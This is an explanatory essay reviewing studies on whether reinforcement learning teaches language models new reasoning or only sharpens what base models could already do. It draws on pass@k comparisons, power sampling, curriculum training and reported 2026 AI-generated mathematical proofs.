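Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models and their trained versions. Both received the same prompt, with no worked examples. One base model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed like this on competition problems that its training had left out:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
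|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. The same thing happened with other models and on programming and visual problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

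Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. These solutions were about as probable as the more likely ones the base model wrote itself. The researchers conclude that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already write, but taught it no new ways to reason.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems. The base model got them wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and its trained version got them right. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so the problems were not far beyond its ability before training.

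This supports a mild form of the hidden ability claim, because ordinary sampling is enough to bring the ability out. But when a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, someone needs an answer key to pick out the correct attempt, and a mathematician working on an open problem doesn't have one.

### Right answers by luck

Given many attempts, a model can also get the right answer without being able to solve the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. A model that narrowed the answer to 50 candidates and guessed among them would almost certainly hit it within 256 attempts, even if all its reasoning was wrong.

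Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program can hardly pass a set of tests by accident.

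*Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a larger check, in which a language model judged the reasoning in 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems. By a strict count, the starting model reached a valid solution to only 5 problems without a thinking phase, but to 25 with one. Reinforcement learning raised the number solved without a thinking phase to 26. Counting lucky answers can therefore greatly overstate a base model's ability, but in this case the training mostly brought the model's short answers up to what its long ones could already do.

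### Sampling in place of training

If training only makes a model favour its more probable solutions, a different way of choosing among them should be able to produce the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using *power sampling*. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which makes probable answers much more likely relative to the rest.

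Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60% but splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 30%. A temperature of ¼ weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so B is chosen 84% of the time. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so A is chosen 61% of the time, because it leads to the single most probable solution.

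Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the result. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then uses a formula that compares the probabilities of the two versions to choose which to keep. During this process, nobody trains the model or tells it which answers are right. The model does this rewriting ten times for every 192 tokens it adds, which takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster.

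For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores for a single final answer were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training hadn't covered. Since no new information entered the model, the improvement must have come from its own probabilities. But sampling at a low temperature alone, which also helped the chess networks, produced more than three quarters of the gain in mathematics.

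Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the chess study's, tested it on 120 AIME problems. Their base model solved 10.0% in one attempt, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain over always choosing the most probable token, and the share of answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%.

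### A few decisions

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the solution, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%, nine-tenths of the way to the trained model's score.

Some of these choices look trivial. The trained model began its solutions with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its score to 13.2%. But making the base model write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check, lowered its score to 4.5%. Using the base model's first choice wherever the two models disagreed brought the score only to 14.7%. The trained model's choices at those points were evidently better than even the base model's first choices.

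With 256 attempts, the base and trained models were level again, at 61.6% and 61.4%. The combination of the two reached 67.5%.

An example shows why both sides can claim this kind of result. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions and the base model gets each right half the time. It then gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, it solves the problem in about 60% of attempts. Training revealed the ability if you count decisions, because the base model often got each one right, but created it if you count solutions, because the base model almost never produced a complete one. There is also no natural number of failed attempts that would prove the base model lacks the ability, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would write any of them given enough attempts.

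### Problems the starting model never solves

Standard reinforcement learning has trouble going further, for a mechanical reason. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for a common method in which the model tries each problem several times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training strengthens or weakens it according to

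(its reward − the average reward) / the spread of the rewards

If one attempt in eight is right, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, which is most likely on the hardest problems, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles whose solutions could not have appeared in their training text. The researchers adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for its puzzles. On one type of puzzle, a small Qwen model failed in all 128 attempts, and ordinary training did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, until the model occasionally came close, and after that rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved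 fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved all of them.

This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability, although people supplied the partial credit that made it possible, and the model had already received some further training. In related tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged training, which found gains beyond the base model on puzzles that the base model had been bad at.

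### What longer training does

Longer training doesn't always help. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model for 20 rounds on the same problems. Between the fifth round and the last, its pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the fall in pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, can hide real learning. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already practically 100%, so further practice on that problem can't improve the score. It can only make the model rely more heavily on the solutions it already produces most often. After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the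 base model had solved. A few of these changes may be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

Other studies also find some growth. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 extra training steps raised a model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, though the training as a whole mostly taught it the expected answer format. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. The range of problems it could solve widened in an early phase, and then it became more reliable within that range over a long second phase.

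The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on worked solutions, that training raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly.

Imitation can therefore add ability too, if the model has better text to imitate. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues needed far fewer solutions. In each of three rounds, they gave a model guidance on 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then used reinforcement learning to help it retain the new methods. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

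### Parts and wholes

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning reveals ability or creates it depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, training makes success more common. If it has every skill the problem needs but can't put them together, training may teach it to combine them. If a skill is missing, reinforcement learning on its own will probably fail.

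A model that has the component skills doesn't always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps fixed this. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models learned new combinations once they had the component skills.

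The best reading of the conflicting studies seems to be that text prediction supplies most of the parts, and reinforcement learning can then build things from them that the base model would hardly ever have built. Text prediction also makes reinforcement learning's search for solutions possible. As Yue and colleagues point out, a language model has so many possible things to write that one starting from nothing would almost never stumble on a solution. Most new mathematics is also built from existing parts, so the result isn't a small achievement just because it combines old skills.

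### The theorems of 2026

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. A rotation in ordinary space moves most points, but points on its axis stay on the axis, which makes the axis an *invariant subspace*. Mathematicians spent decades asking whether every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a linear rule that moves its points without stretching them by more than a fixed factor. The proof shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

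An internal Claude model produced the argument. Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. There is also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild, in which the proof passed three separate checkers and the formal statement matched the original problem. Mathematicians had already constructed such operators for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces. The model may well have learned from those constructions, but people who knew them had not settled the question for Hilbert spaces.

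In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not advanced for at least ten years. An early version of Astra produced them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, each came with a Lean proof and a walkthrough of the model's written reasoning. The article puts the cost at roughly $2,000 for all ten, while the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) gives it as under $2,000 for each. Either figure is less per problem than a mathematician earns in about a month.

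The kind of luck that inflates AIME scores can't explain these results, because a model can't guess its way through a long proof that a computer checks line by line. Selection is harder to rule out. Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same money on without success. For an earlier set of research problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that people sometimes chose the best of a few attempts, and that the company passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style. This doesn't make a correct proof less correct, but it affects how often we should expect the model to find one.

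Sometimes a person does a larger share of the work. A mathematician at Anthropic said in November that he had solved a famous problem with Claude's help, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). When a person and a model work together like that, it is hard to tell how much either could have done alone.

### Research without an answer key

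Models are much weaker at research whose results can't be checked automatically. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

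*An apple picking model for AI R&D* finds a similar divide in work on making AI programs faster. An AI system wrote a version of some code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold that ran more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better. People made some of the deeper advances, such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's numbers during training. Muon cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest by 21%.

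A machine can score results in mathematics and code speed, and reinforcement learning depends on such scores. If reading human text had already given models a general ability to out-reason researchers, that ability would probably show more in open-ended work. Their weaker results there are therefore weak evidence that training on checkable problems contributed much to the mathematical results. Open-ended research also takes longer, depends on taste and is harder to grade fairly, which could also explain the difference.

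In parts of mathematics, these systems now produce results beyond anything people had managed, which is the best support so far for the claim that they reason better than people in a particular domain. But the systems combine text prediction, reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. The written reasoning matters a great deal, because even Astra goes wrong after a few dependent steps when it can't write. The studies that separate the effects of these components mostly use small open models and school or competition problems. Making the same comparison for a theorem would mean giving the base model of the system that proved it the same problem, the same room to write and a Lean checker, and counting the attempts until the checker accepted a proof.
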